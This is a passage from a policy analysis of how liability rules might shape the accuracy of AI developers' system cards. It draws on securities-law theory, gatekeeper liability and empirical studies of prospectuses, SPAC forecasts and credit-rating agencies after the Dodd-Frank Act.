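The due diligence defence looks better than strict liability in the table only because the court there can recognise a good check. Suppose the developer could instead spend $0.1 million on interviews, signed forms and a thick file that find no errors. If that satisfies a court, the developer will choose it over the real check. It will then publish a claim that is false one time in five, and the people who relied on it will recover nothing. Under strict liability, the developer would gain nothing from the file, because it pays less only if there are fewer errors.

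Courts can also be too demanding or unpredictable. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that a judge will reject its check, the expected cost of publishing rises to $0.625 million, so it withholds the claim worth $0.6 million. Publishing makes sense only if the developer is at least 60% confident in its defence. Judges have had decades to work out what counts as a reasonable investigation of a company's accounts, but they would have to start almost from nothing with tests of an AI model.

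### Silence and vaguer wording

Readers may be better off without a claim that is often false and too expensive for anyone to check. But a developer may also withhold useful claims, because it pays for the harm its mistakes cause and collects only part of the benefit when its claims are true. The claim about malware might be worth $0.6 million to the developer in sales and $2 million to customers, who could use it to choose a safer model. The developer would still drop it to avoid a cost of $0.75 million.

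Developers are even more likely to drop unflattering disclosures, since these bring in no sales. A developer that publishes them voluntarily does so for its reputation, out of conviction or to keep regulators happy, and a small expected liability could outweigh any of these reasons. Developers may also drop claims that are hard to verify. If the second team could lower the chance of error only from 20% to 15%, perhaps because it would repeat a flaw in the original test, the check would save $0.25 million, too little for the developer to pay for it. Liability would then remove the claim from many system cards, and the claim would be no more accurate where it remained.

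If a system card omits a test result, customers might assume the result was bad, which would give developers with good results a reason to publish them. But this works only if customers know that the developer has the result. Developers also retire tests that have become too easy, so a missing result is weak evidence of a bad one.

A developer can also keep the claim but make it vaguer. Suppose it writes that the safeguards "usually" block requests for malware. Even without a check, that statement has a 2% chance of being false, so its expected liability is $0.1 million. If it brings in $0.3 million of business, the developer gains $0.2 million. With the precise claim, the developer would lose $0.15 million under strict liability and gain $0.1 million with a due diligence defence. It therefore prefers the vague version under both rules. With the defence, it would choose the precise claim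 only if the vague one brought in less than $0.2 million of business.

### When publication is compulsory

If the law requires the developer to publish the figure, its commercial value no longer matters. With L at $10 million, the developer checks and publishes under either rule, and the figure is false one time in 20. The main difference is that the developer bears the loss from these remaining errors under strict liability, while customers bear it if there is a due diligence defence. With L at $1 million, the penalty is too small to make the developer check, so it obeys the law by publishing an unchecked figure.

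The law would also have to define the figure precisely. If it required only "a description of safeguards", a developer could comply with a vague statement that its safeguards "usually" work. Companies can avoid the disclosure rules and strict liability of securities law by not selling securities to the public. A developer could similarly avoid the rules for system cards by keeping its model for internal use or not building it. A card with 100 compulsory claims, each costing $0.75 million, would add $75 million to the cost of a release. The largest companies could afford that, but it could stop a small developer from releasing free models.

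### When a third party can help

The developer in the model checks its own work. Legislators could also make an outsider liable, hoping it would catch what the developer missed or ignored. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) gave the name "gatekeeper liability" to rules that penalise private parties who could have disrupted misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it.

Kraakman set three conditions for a good gatekeeper, which Huang summarises in a University of Chicago dissertation. The gatekeeper must be able to detect or stop misconduct before the authorities can, do so at lower cost, and already have some incentive to try. *Beyond Liability* (Cunningham 2007) adds that clients must be unable to proceed without the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper also needs enough influence to make the client correct its statements, and enough other business to resist a bribe from any one client.

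Third-party evaluators of AI models don't yet fit this description well. If a developer can release a model without an evaluator's approval, making the evaluator liable would not let it block the release, so a legislature would also have to require the evaluator's signature. An evaluator also can't detect much unless the developer gives it access to the model and the test records.

An evaluator with few clients may also have less reason to put its reputation ahead of one client's fee. Coffee (2019), in *Why Do Auditors Fail?*, describes the traditional view that an auditor with many clients would be irrational to risk its reputation for one client's fee. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so an evaluator that specialises in them may depend heavily on each one.

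Even auditors with thousands of clients may not protect their reputations as carefully as this view assumes. Partnoy compares reputation to other assets, which owners may run down when that is profitable. For example, an auditor might accept doubtful accounts to keep a client that also buys consulting. Gerner-Beuerle (2010) argues in *The Market for Securities and Its Regulation Through Gatekeepers* that reputation disciplines gatekeepers only if clients and investors can tell good work from bad and have enough firms to choose from. In 2002, four firms audited 97% of US public companies with sales above $250 million.

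Coffee adds that investors rely on the auditor but managers hire it, and managers may prefer an undemanding audit. Auditors then compete by cutting costs. In 2017, an international group of audit regulators reported deficiencies in 40% of the audits its members had inspected. A deficient audit doesn't mean that the accounts were false, but the figure suggests that reputation alone doesn't ensure careful work. The same conflict of interest would arise if an AI developer chose and paid its own evaluator.

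Liability is meant to correct these incentives, but it can also make gatekeepers defensive. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists as a recognised flaw of such liability that gatekeepers may try harder to escape it than to prevent wrongdoing. Cunningham gives the example of auditors, who have long resisted any duty to look for fraud because showing that they can find it may make them liable for missing it. Pritchard (2005), in *The Irrational Auditor and Irrational Liability*, suggests that less liability in some areas might produce accounts that are at least as accurate, at lower cost. An evaluator worried about lawsuits might likewise confirm that a developer had run a test but refuse to say whether the test was any good.

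Most of this theory also assumes a single gatekeeper, or several who work independently. Tuch notes that the gatekeepers on a large transaction depend on one another, as WorldCom's banks depended on Arthur Andersen. If one evaluator tests a model and another reviews the conclusions, each may leave the difficult part to the other. Huang notes that when evaluators compete for the same work, a client turned away by one can look for another. A strict evaluator may then protect itself by turning a client away without improving the system card, unless the law limits who can sign.

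### How much a third party should owe

Partnoy and Coffee concluded that the due diligence defence had failed and that gatekeepers should be strictly liable up to a limit. In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), Partnoy complained that underwriters, accountants and lawyers spent heavily on building a defence and then on litigating whether it was good enough, while frauds went undetected. Underwriters rarely paid damages, partly because their clients had promised to reimburse them. Law firms spent long hours on investigations and then gave extremely narrow opinions.

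Partnoy proposed removing the due diligence defence. A gatekeeper would agree in advance to pay a published share of whatever the company paid for fraud in the part of the document the gatekeeper had worked on. The share might be 10%, with a legal minimum of perhaps 1% to 5%. Investors could treat the share as a measure of the gatekeeper's confidence. Coffee (2004), in *Gatekeeper Failure and Reform*, preferred to cap liability based on the gatekeeper's income, such as at ten times its highest recent annual income from that client. He did not extend strict liability to lawyers.

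For an evaluator that earns $200,000 a year from a developer, the two limits work out very differently:

| Developer's liability | Evaluator pays under a 10% share | Most the evaluator could pay under ten times its income |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.1 million | $1 million |
| $10 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| $100 million | $10 million | $2 million |

Partnoy's main criticism of Coffee's limit is that it doesn't depend on the size of the harm. Gatekeepers would take too much care over small frauds and too little over large ones. The limit would also discourage them from charging risky clients more, since every extra $1 of income would raise their maximum liability by $10. Coffee worried that using a percentage instead could bankrupt the gatekeeper. If a very large company's shares lost $50 billion in value, 10% of that would be $5 billion. Partnoy replied that companies pay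 only a fraction of such losses, and that the average securities class action settlement was $24.3 million in 2002.

Even if liability is manageable on average, one bad case can destroy a firm. A 10% share of the WorldCom underwriters' settlements would have been more than $600 million. The danger is greater for system cards because damages are uncapped, and no evaluator could promise to pay a percentage of an unlimited amount. Coffee's limit of ten times what the evaluator charged the developer gives insurers a known maximum, but an evaluator that worked for free would owe nothing.

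Coffee also doubted that companies and gatekeepers would bargain for a high percentage. The few large audit firms might all settle on the minimum, investors might ignore the number during a boom, and managers might prefer a gatekeeper with little at stake. Partnoy answered that a published percentage could help smaller firms compete, but conceded that managers' preferences were a serious problem, so the law would need to set a minimum.

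The choice of limit also affects the evaluator's incentive when regulators raise penalties but catch fewer errors. In the developer's model, doubling L to $20 million and halving q to 0.25 doesn't change the developer's expected liability. But Huang shows that a similar change can weaken a gatekeeper's incentive to stop misconduct, because regulators who catch fewer wrongdoers also catch fewer of the gatekeepers who missed them. With Coffee's $2 million maximum, the evaluator's expected cost for each false claim it approves falls from $1 million to $0.5 million. With Partnoy's 10% share, it stays at $0.5 million, because the evaluator's payment doubles along with the developer's.

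### Careful and careless clients

Even if its liability is limited, an evaluator still has a cost that it can pass on to clients through higher fees. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) argues that these higher fees may drive away honest clients and leave the dishonest ones. When clients are equally honest but differ in how careful they are, higher fees can likewise drive away the careful ones.

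Suppose an evaluator has ten clients and must pay $1 million whenever someone catches a false claim it approved. Half of the false claims it approves are caught. Eight clients are careful, and their claims are false 5% of the time. The other two are careless, and their claims are false 50% of the time. The expected liability is $25,000 for a careful client and $250,000 for a careless one. If the evaluator can't tell them apart, it adds the average, $70,000, to every bill.

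A careful developer that values the endorsement at $60,000 more than the old fee now leaves. Careless developers stay because they gain more from the evaluator's credibility and would pay up to $300,000 extra. The evaluator finds that its costs have risen and adds $250,000 to each bill. Only careless developers now buy its endorsement, and once customers realise this, no developer will want to pay for it.

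This result holds only if the evaluator can't tell which clients are careful, and liability gives the evaluator a reason to find out. If a $30,000 inspection reveals this, the evaluator can turn away the other clients and charge each careful one $55,000 more without losing them. With a due diligence defence, the evaluator need add only the $30,000, provided that courts accept the inspection as reasonable. A law requiring every developer to hire an evaluator would stop careful developers from leaving, but it couldn't force evaluators to offer the service for less than their expected losses.

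### What to look for in the evidence

If the model is right, stricter liability should lead to more verification, but only where the expected penalty exceeds the cost of checking. A law with small penalties or rare enforcement should have little effect. Fewer later corrections would be better evidence of success than longer due diligence files alone, provided that outsiders examined claims equally closely before and after the change.

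Omissions should increase first among voluntary and unflattering disclosures, and much less among figures that the law requires. Vaguer wording is harder to detect because the number of disclosures may stay the same or rise while they lose dates, figures and test conditions.

Theory predicts that third parties would raise their fees, most of all for clients that are hard to investigate. Some would narrow what they vouch for or withdraw altogether, as credit-rating agencies did in 2010 when Congress exposed them to Section 11 liability. Withdrawal would be most common where the possible damages are large compared with the fee and the third party cannot reliably check what the client tells it.

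## Studies of company disclosure under stricter and looser securities liability

In the more than 90 years since the 1933 Act passed, researchers have tested whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies describe themselves more accurately. They have had to rely on historical comparisons because no legislature has assigned companies to strict or lenient liability at random. Few of their studies count false statements. Most measure share prices instead, because a sharp rise or fall after the shares are sold suggests that the prospectus gave buyers the wrong idea of the company.

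### New shares before and after 1933

The economist George Stigler published the best-known early test in 1964. He compared how investors in new shares fared in the 1920s and after the SEC began regulating new issues, and found little difference. According to a critical account on ProMarket, he concluded that the registration rules had "no important effect on the quality of new securities". Gregg Jarrell repeated the exercise in 1981 with a sample that began in 1926. According to Hilke (1984), in *Early Mandatory Disclosure Regulations*, Jarrell also found only small differences and judged that the market before SEC regulation had mostly priced new shares correctly.

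Average returns are a poor measure of accuracy, though, because better information narrows the spread of buyers' gains and losses without changing the average. Suppose one new company will turn out to be worth $15 a share and another $5, but buyers can't tell from the prospectuses which is which. They pay about $10 for each, gain $5 on one, lose $5 on the other and break even overall. With accurate prospectuses, they would pay $15 and $5 and break even on each, so the average return would be the same.

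Simon (1989), in *The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information*, compared how widely investors' forecast errors varied before and after the Act. Simon measured the error for each new issue as its abnormal return, the part that general market movements don't explain. These errors varied significantly less after the Act. Simon also allowed for whether the company had sold shares before and whether a third party had appraised the issue. Investors had already formed sensible expectations before 1933 where information was easy to obtain.

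The narrower spread could mean that prospectuses improved, but Jarrell found fewer high-risk new issues after 1933. If speculative companies stopped selling shares to the public, the spread would have narrowed even if no prospectus improved. A study of system cards could have the same problem, since the error rate would fall if developers with doubtful claims stopped publishing them.

These studies also cannot separate the effect of liability from that of compulsory disclosure. Federal disclosure rules, government review of filings and Section 11 arrived together, in the middle of a depression. Hilke points out that state laws already required companies to disclose nearly everything on the 1933 Act's list, and companies could escape those laws only by not selling in the states that had them. By the early 1930s, an application to list on the New York Stock Exchange had to cover 22 items, and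 railways had been filing detailed annual reports with a federal commission since 1920. Stigler and Jarrell therefore compared one period of compulsory disclosure with another.

Even if the required contents hardly changed, liability and enforcement may not explain any improvement, because states were rewriting their own laws in the same years. Researchers also disagree about how much the earlier rules had mattered. *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings* (Binz and Graham, 2022) describes those rules as weakly enforced and easy to avoid. If so, the federal laws may have changed what companies disclosed in practice.

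### How investors reacted to the new filings

In one version of *Mandatory vs. contractual disclosure in securities markets*, Mahoney and Mei studied New York Stock Exchange companies that filed documents under the new federal laws between 1933 and 1935. The extra disclosures in these filings mostly concerned managers' pay and who owned the shares. If a filing contained news, trading should have changed when it appeared. Mahoney and Mei checked volatility, turnover, the gap between buying and selling prices, and other measures, and found almost no sign that investors learned anything from the extra disclosures. Another version of the paper shows that the method could detect news, because prices and trading volumes did move when listed companies announced their earnings.

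This test can detect the disclosure of new facts, but not better checking of information that companies already report. If the fear of a lawsuit led a company to correct its profit figure before publishing it, investors would have seen only the corrected figure, so they would have had no correction to react to.

Binz and Graham came closer to measuring whether investors believed the figures. They studied the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which required listed companies to publish audited accounts. They compared companies that had already been disclosing their sales before the Act with companies that had published accounts but left sales out. After the Act, share prices in the three days around each earnings announcement responded more strongly to a given amount of earnings news, and the increase was larger for the companies that had left out their sales.

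The response grew immediately, although the secretive companies began reporting sales only gradually. It also grew more in industries and states where the SEC was more active. Both findings suggest that enforcement made the existing figures more believable, apart from any effect of the new sales figures. But the 1934 Act also introduced accounting standards and compulsory audits, and investors who sue for fraud under it must prove scienter. The study is therefore evidence for enforcement in general, but only weak evidence about strict liability.

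The most recent work on the same law, Zhao, Li and Xu's *Does Securities Regulation Matter?* (2026), points in a similar direction. It graded New York Stock Exchange companies by how well they had disclosed before 1934. Share prices became steadier after the Act, and significantly more so at companies with poor records, whose shares also became easier to trade. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to greater openness, which made manipulation harder in their view. But the Act also banned several kinds of manipulation outright, and those bans could have steadied the same shares.

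### Audits of the same company under two standards

An auditor faces liability under Section 11 when it certifies the accounts in a company's initial public offering. When it audits the same company a year or two later, investors who sue over those annual accounts generally have to prove scienter. Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008), in *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees*, used this difference to test whether greater liability changes an audit.

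Venkataraman and colleagues looked at accruals, the part of reported profit that does not come from cash the company has already received or paid. Accruals depend on estimates, such as how many customers will pay their bills, so managers who want to look profitable can adjust them. A company that netted $10 million in cash from its business and reported a profit of $9 million has accruals of minus $1 million. They found that audited accruals were negative before the offering and lower than afterwards.

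A company about to sell shares wants its profits to look high, so its own incentives would lead to the opposite result. Of these studies, this one also comes closest to holding the company fixed while the standard of fault changes. But companies change when they go public. They spend the new money on expansion, sell more on credit and hold more inventory, all of which can raise accruals even if everyone follows the accounting rules. The SEC also reviews a first offering closely, which gives the auditor another reason to be careful.

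Low accruals suggest that a company's accounting is cautious, but cautious accounting can be inaccurate. An auditor worried about lawsuits might make a company understate its profits, because buyers who pay too little for their shares do not sue. An evaluator could likewise make a developer state in its system card that its safeguards block 95% of harmful requests when the tests showed 99%. The figure would be wrong, even though fewer customers would trust the model too much.

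In 1995 Congress made it harder to sue companies and their auditors. Lee and Mande reported in 2003 that abnormal accruals, the accounting adjustments that a company's ordinary business does not explain, then rose among clients of the largest audit firms. This fits the idea that liability had restrained optimistic accounting. But the late 1990s were also boom years, when managers had unusually strong reasons to report high profits.

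### Revising the prospectus

A company going public usually files a draft prospectus and revises it over about three months while its bankers find out what investors will pay. Hanley and Hoberg (2011), in *Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings*, used software to compare successive versions for 1,623 US offerings from 1997 to 2005. They set aside the largest early revision, made mostly in response to the SEC's comments, and studied the changes each company chose to make.

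About 38% of the companies made few voluntary changes. When one of these companies also changed its offer price substantially, Hanley and Hoberg inferred that it had learned something important and left it out. Investors later sued over disclosures in 165 of the offerings, and the companies that had made few changes were significantly more likely to be sued.

Those companies also sold their shares more cheaply. Their share prices rose by an average of 46.6% on the first day of trading, compared with 32.6% for companies that revised more. Section 11 damages never count from more than the offering price, so setting a low price reduces the damages investors could claim. If a bank sells shares at $15 and they trade at $20, investors have no Section 11 loss to claim even if the price then falls to $16. Hanley and Hoberg concluded that companies and underwriters choose between telling investors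 more and charging them less.

Companies that learned bad news and had to cut their offer price tended to revise the prospectus, while those that learned good news were more likely to keep quiet, perhaps because a rival could use it. The theory in the previous section predicted the opposite, that unflattering disclosures would disappear first. Hanley and Hoberg's explanation is that bad news about a newly listed company soon comes out, the share price falls, and investors then have both a loss and evidence of an omission. A developer would have the same reason to disclose a weakness that users will find within weeks, but not one that appears only in its internal test logs.

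Investors named underwriters in 55 of the 165 suits, and 52 of those were Section 11 cases. Hanley and Hoberg estimated that a lead underwriter lost about $131 million of new offerings in the year after a Section 11 suit, while other suits had no measurable effect on its market share. The damage to the underwriter's reputation from a Section 11 suit was therefore in addition to anything it paid in court.

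The study compares companies with different exposure to lawsuits under the same law, so it cannot show what a stricter standard would do. Heavy revision does not necessarily make a prospectus more accurate, and a lawsuit is only an allegation. The finding on price is also in dispute. *Securities litigation, withdrawal risk and initial public offerings*, which covers offerings filed between 1996 and 2005, found that companies at higher risk of being sued paid their underwriters slightly more but did not sell their shares more cheaply.

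An earlier study, *The Information Content of IPO Prospectuses* (Hanley and Hoberg, 2010), separated boilerplate from text specific to the company. Offer prices were closer to what the market then paid when prospectuses had more specific content, and further from it when they had more boilerplate. More of the specific content came from well-regarded underwriters and from the section in which managers explain the company's results. Boilerplate is therefore associated with worse-informed pricing, but the study could not test whether lawsuits cause boilerplate, because Section 11 applied to every prospectus in it.

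### Liability rules in 49 countries

Comparing countries brings in much larger differences in the law. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006), in *What Works in Securities Laws?*, asked a lawyer in each of 49 countries about the rules for selling new shares in December 2000. They scored liability by how much an investor must prove to recover losses from a misleading prospectus:

| Score | What the investor must prove |
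|---|---|
| 1 | The prospectus was misleading |
| 2/3 | Also that the investor relied on it, that it caused the loss, or both |
| 1/3 | Also that the defendant was negligent |
| 0 | Intent or gross negligence, or the investor has no claim at all |

For each country, they scored the liability of issuers and directors, underwriters, and accountants separately, then averaged the three scores. The United States scored 1, the United Kingdom 0.66, Denmark 0.55 and Germany 0.

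Countries with stricter liability had larger stock markets, after allowing for income, the quality of the courts and shareholders' other rights. An increase in strictness about as large as the difference between Denmark and the United States was associated with 28% more listed companies per head and a rise of 0.23 in the ratio of the value of shares held by outside investors to national income. That rise is substantial, since the ratio ranged from almost zero in Uruguay to 1.44 in Switzerland.

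Countries that made suing easier also tended to require more disclosure, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. When La Porta and colleagues included both in the same analysis, along with the powers of regulators, stricter disclosure requirements were still associated with larger markets on every measure. Easier suing still had a statistically significant association with the value of outside shareholdings, the volume of trading and how easily companies could raise money, but not with the number of listed companies. They acknowledge that they cannot be certain these relationships are causal.

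Market size is also a poor measure of how accurate prospectuses are. The study does offer some reassurance that strict liability need not deter companies from listing, since the countries with the toughest rules had many listings. However, it cannot help a legislature choose between strict liability and a due diligence defence. American underwriters have that defence but still received the top score, because investors do not have to prove that they were careless.

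### Forecasts and the 1995 safe harbour

A company's revenue forecast is like a developer's prediction of how a model will behave after release. The 1995 law that made suing harder also created a safe harbour for forecasts, which protects a public company from private suits if it labels the forecast as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even if the warnings are missing or inadequate, an investor has to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false.

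Dambra, Even-Tov and George (2021) explain in *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* that Congress left initial public offerings (IPOs) out of the safe harbour because it doubted the reliability of information from private companies. Companies going public through an IPO therefore rarely publish forecasts. But a private company could also reach the stock market by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell that sells its own shares first and then has about two years to find a business to merge with. Because the business was joining a company that was already listed, most lawyers thought the safe harbour covered its forecasts.

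In *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (2022), Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues examined about 20 years of SPAC mergers and found that 80% included projections, which reached nearly four years ahead on average. Companies met only 35% of the revenue forecasts that were old enough to check, whereas an unbiased forecaster would expect to meet about half. The average projection was for revenue to grow by 116% a year, while revenue at companies that had recently gone public through IPOs had grown by 41%.

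A few extreme forecasts pulled that average up. Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar (2023), in *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?*, studied 480 mergers announced between 2010 and mid-2022, and the median forecast was for compound revenue growth of 39% a year. Higher forecasts still did harm. Small investors bought more of the shares when the forecast was higher, but the study found no reliable sign that institutions did. The companies with the highest forecasts did worse than similar companies over the following year and were more likely to face class actions, despite the safe harbour.

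Weaker liability may not explain the optimism, because SPAC mergers also differ from IPOs in other ways. They attract younger and more speculative businesses. The SPAC's founders typically receive a fifth of its shares, which are worthless unless shareholders approve a merger. Blankespoor and colleagues also found that only 38% of the companies issued any forecast in the year after merging, and those forecasts extended about seven months ahead. The safe harbour still covered the companies, but they no longer had a merger to promote. Forecasts that companies publish when going public in other countries tend to be optimistic too.

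In January 2024 the SEC adopted rules that made the safe harbour unavailable to SPACs and required them to disclose the main assumptions behind any projections. Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC Adopts New Rules Regarding SPAC Transactions* explains that the business being acquired must also take responsibility for the registration statement, which exposes it to liability under Section 11. While the SEC was still considering the change, the law review article *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor* (2022) argued that removing the safe harbour would not put SPAC mergers and IPOs on an equal footing.

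The number of SPAC offerings had already fallen sharply in 2022, which makes it hard to compare disclosure before and after the change. Yao used a simulation instead, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (2026). Yao first examined 709 conference calls about SPAC mergers and found that about 12% of the sentences were forward-looking, mostly with specific plans and dates. In 2021, for example, the carmaker Polestar gave launch years for three future models, two of which were late. In the simulation, giving SPACs the same liability as IPOs blocked 115 weak mergers and saved less sophisticated investors about $5.75 billion, but it also reduced the value of private companies by about $9.8 billion because they lost a way to raise money.

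Those totals depend on the model's assumptions, including that forecasts help experienced investors pick out good companies. If that is right, a rule that keeps companies from publishing forecasts hurts the investors best able to use them. Yao would rather let companies publish forecasts but require them to show their assumptions and a pessimistic case. Regulators could ask the same of an AI developer that predicts how often its safeguards will fail.

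### Which parts of accuracy changed

The clearest difference is that companies say less under stricter liability. Four out of five companies published projections when they thought the safe harbour protected them, while companies facing Section 11 liability in an IPO rarely do. Differences between the two kinds of company explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it, since IPO companies have just as much reason to advertise their prospects. The forecasts investors lost were wrong about two times in three, so they lost less from this silence than the size of the gap would imply.

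The evidence that liability reduces false statements is weaker, and no one has reliably measured the size of the effect. Accruals were lower where auditors faced Section 11 liability and higher after Congress relaxed the law, which suggests that liability discourages companies from making their results look better than they are. None of the studies compared the number of errors under strict and lenient standards.

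Misleading omissions may also have fallen, at least for bad news that investors would soon discover. The companies Hanley and Hoberg studied disclosed such news more readily than good news, but the study had no comparison group under a different law, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference was due to Section 11. The effect on vague wording is unknown.

Forecasts disappeared from IPOs because companies were free to leave them out, while audited accounts stayed because the law requires them. On this evidence, voluntary predictions would be the most likely to disappear from system cards under a liability rule, and a legislature would have to require any particular test results it wanted to keep in them.

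## Evidence on third parties who vouch: credit raters, pollution auditors and product certifiers

An outside firm that vouches for a company has to decide whether the fee is worth the risk. In July 2010, Congress raised that risk for credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The agencies refused to accept the added risk, and within days the SEC's staff let bond sales continue without the agencies' consent.

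### How the credit raters refused

The safest credit rating is AAA. Bonds rated BBB- or better are "investment grade", and anything lower is "speculative". Since the mid-1970s the borrower has usually paid for its own rating. In 2007 and 2008, large numbers of highly rated securities built from mortgages and other loans defaulted, and many critics partly blamed the agencies' generous grades for the financial crisis.

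Until 2010, SEC Rule 436(g) shielded officially recognised credit rating agencies from liability under Section 11. A company could print its rating in a registration statement without making the agency an expert whom investors could sue under that section. The SEC raised the idea of repealing the rule in October 2009. According to the International Institute of Law and Finance's *Petition for Policy Clarification on Credit Rating Agencies* (2023), the agencies threatened to stop providing ratings if they became liable as experts. Congress repealed the rule anyway in the Dodd-Frank Act, which became law on July 21, 2010.

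According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2010), a company could now print a rating only if the agency consented to be named as an expert. Fitch, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and DBRS all refused. They would keep rating bonds and publishing the results, but would not allow their ratings in a document that exposed them to liability under Section 11. Fitch argued that ratings contain predictions, which "by their nature cannot be verified as facts".

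Sellers of ordinary corporate bonds could leave the rating out. But another SEC rule required sellers of asset-backed securities (bonds whose payments come from a pool of loans) to disclose any rating on which the sale depended. They could not comply without the agencies' consent, so new public offerings of these securities stopped.

Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, had been about to sell $1.082 billion of bonds backed by car loans. On July 22 it asked the SEC's staff for permission to leave the ratings out. The staff replied the same day that for the next six months they would not recommend action against any issuer of asset-backed securities that did so. Ford then sold $1.387 billion of bonds, more than planned, on better terms than its banks had first suggested, according to the Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Prices ABS Amid Uncertainty*.

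The agencies had not changed their minds by November. In a second letter, *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010), the SEC's staff accepted that registered offerings of asset-backed securities could not take place without the relief and extended it "pending further notice". An industry group told the Asset Securitization Report that the whole public market would have closed in late January without the extension.

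The agencies could keep refusing because they lost little business by doing so. Borrowers still paid for ratings, and investors could still look them up. An auditor that refuses, by contrast, loses the work, because a company cannot register securities without audited accounts and the auditor's consent to their use.

The relief remained in place for many years after the emergency ended. In the 2023 petition, a group of researchers and policy advisers complained that the SEC had overridden a clear command from Congress and asked it to withdraw the letter. They conceded that some agencies might then refuse to rate and that some markets might shrink, but they expected other agencies to accept the liability and charge for it. In a comment on an SEC consultation that began in September 2025, SIFMA, a securities industry trade group, noted that the rule requiring issuers to name their rating agencies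 was still in force, although issuers had not done so since the repeal.

So nobody has seen how the large rating agencies behave under Section 11. The episode does show how a few firms can defeat a liability rule by declining to sign. An AI evaluator could likewise keep its name out of a system card and publish its findings on its own website. If the law required an evaluator's signature, a handful of refusals would hold up every new model, and officials would face the same pressure to waive the requirement. But AI evaluators are far smaller than Moody's or S&P, and one that depended on a few developers for its income might not be able to keep refusing for long.

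### More accurate ratings or more cautious ones?

Other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act took effect immediately. An investor suing a rating agency for fraud now had to show only that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate reasonably, not that it knew its rating was false or was reckless about whether it was. The Act also made it easier for the SEC to punish agencies. Investors still had to show scienter, which made the standard more lenient toward agencies than Section 11, but careless work became riskier.

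In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) tested whether ratings improved. They compared rating announcements from before and after the Act, using 26,625 announcements on the bonds of non-financial US companies from January 2006 to May 2012.

| Measure | Result after the Act |
|---|---|
| Odds of a speculative rating | 1.19 times as high |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times as high |
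| Average fall in bond price on a downgrade | 0.65%, compared with 1.02% before |
| Average fall in share price on a downgrade | 1.25%, compared with 2.46% before |
| Bond price reaction to an upgrade | No change |

The odds in the table are adjusted for differences in the companies' finances. In the raw data, false warnings became less common because the economy was recovering and companies were healthier. After this adjustment, a typical bond's chance of receiving a false warning rose by about 14 percentage points.

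Dimitrov and colleagues concluded that the agencies had become more cautious and less informative. Investors sue over ratings that were too high and almost never over ratings that were too low, so an agency can protect itself by rating every company lower. Investors then react less to a downgrade, since it may reflect the agency's fear of a lawsuit more than news about the company. The effects were strongest in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P had the most valuable reputations to protect. In those industries, the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold.

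The measure of false warnings is less damning than it sounds, because it counts every speculative rating on a bond that did not default within a year. Few speculative bonds default that soon, so the count rises almost automatically when ratings fall. Dimitrov and colleagues got the same result with a two-year limit and with a lower cut-off for what counts as a warning. But no bond in their sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating. By this measure there were no over-optimistic ratings for the law to prevent, so the study could detect the drawback of extra caution but not its main benefit. It also left out the mortgage securities that prompted Congress to act.

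*Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, a later study by Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, disputes the finding on downgrades. It used 1,180 rating events from 2003 to 2014, separated the financial crisis from the years before it, and found that prices reacted most strongly to downgrades during the crisis. The earlier study, by Dimitrov and colleagues, included the whole crisis in its "before" period, so reactions returning to normal could look like downgrades becoming less informative. Dimitrov and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. Their results on rating levels and false warnings held up when they allowed for economic growth and stock prices, and they found no comparable drop in share price reactions after the 2001 recession.

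Jankowitsch and colleagues found that downgrades moved bond prices more after the Act than in the calm years before the crisis, but only for companies that were simple to analyse. The larger reactions ranged from 0.71% to 1.11%, depending on the measure of complexity. They found no significant change for banks or for companies with many lines of business or operations in many places. They reason that investigating a complex company costs more, so the Act's new incentives were too weak to make agencies do the extra work. The developer in the earlier model likewise skipped a check when it was expensive and the expected penalty was small.

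However, liability may have contributed little to the improvement for simple companies. The Dodd-Frank Act also required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules, which had given investors a reason to want high ratings whether or not they were accurate. Insurers and mutual funds still used ratings to calculate their required capital or decide what they could buy. Jankowitsch and colleagues found the improvement mainly in bonds of which these investors held little. The threat of lawsuits applied to all the bonds, so this pattern suggests that the change in demand was a cause.

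*The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (Ferreira, Landsman and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence about liability. It found that after the Act, agencies waited for more quarters of good accounts before raising a rating. They were then less likely to reverse the upgrade, and the company was less likely to default. The extra caution was concentrated in industries where lawsuits are common, as one would expect if liability caused it. Downgrades hardly changed. One objection, made in the 2023 petition, is that the study assumes greater legal liability although the SEC never put the Section 11 change into effect. The study is therefore weak evidence about Section 11, but the Act did make fraud suits easier.

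Another part of the Act complicates all these comparisons. In October 2010 the agencies lost their exemption from a rule that bars companies from privately giving important information to selected outsiders. Ederington, Goh and colleagues found in *Are Bond Ratings Informative?* that share prices then stopped responding to rating changes, although bond prices still did. With less private information, the agencies would have had less to tell shareholders, however carefully they worked.

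On balance, the agencies seem to have demanded more evidence before giving good news, but whether their ratings became more accurate overall is still in dispute. An AI evaluator that could be sued only for wrongly calling a model safe would probably behave similarly, testing longer before endorsing a model and giving more warnings that later proved unnecessary. If the model were too complex to assess at a reasonable cost, the evaluator might add the warnings without doing the tests.

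### Choosing auditors at random in Gujarat

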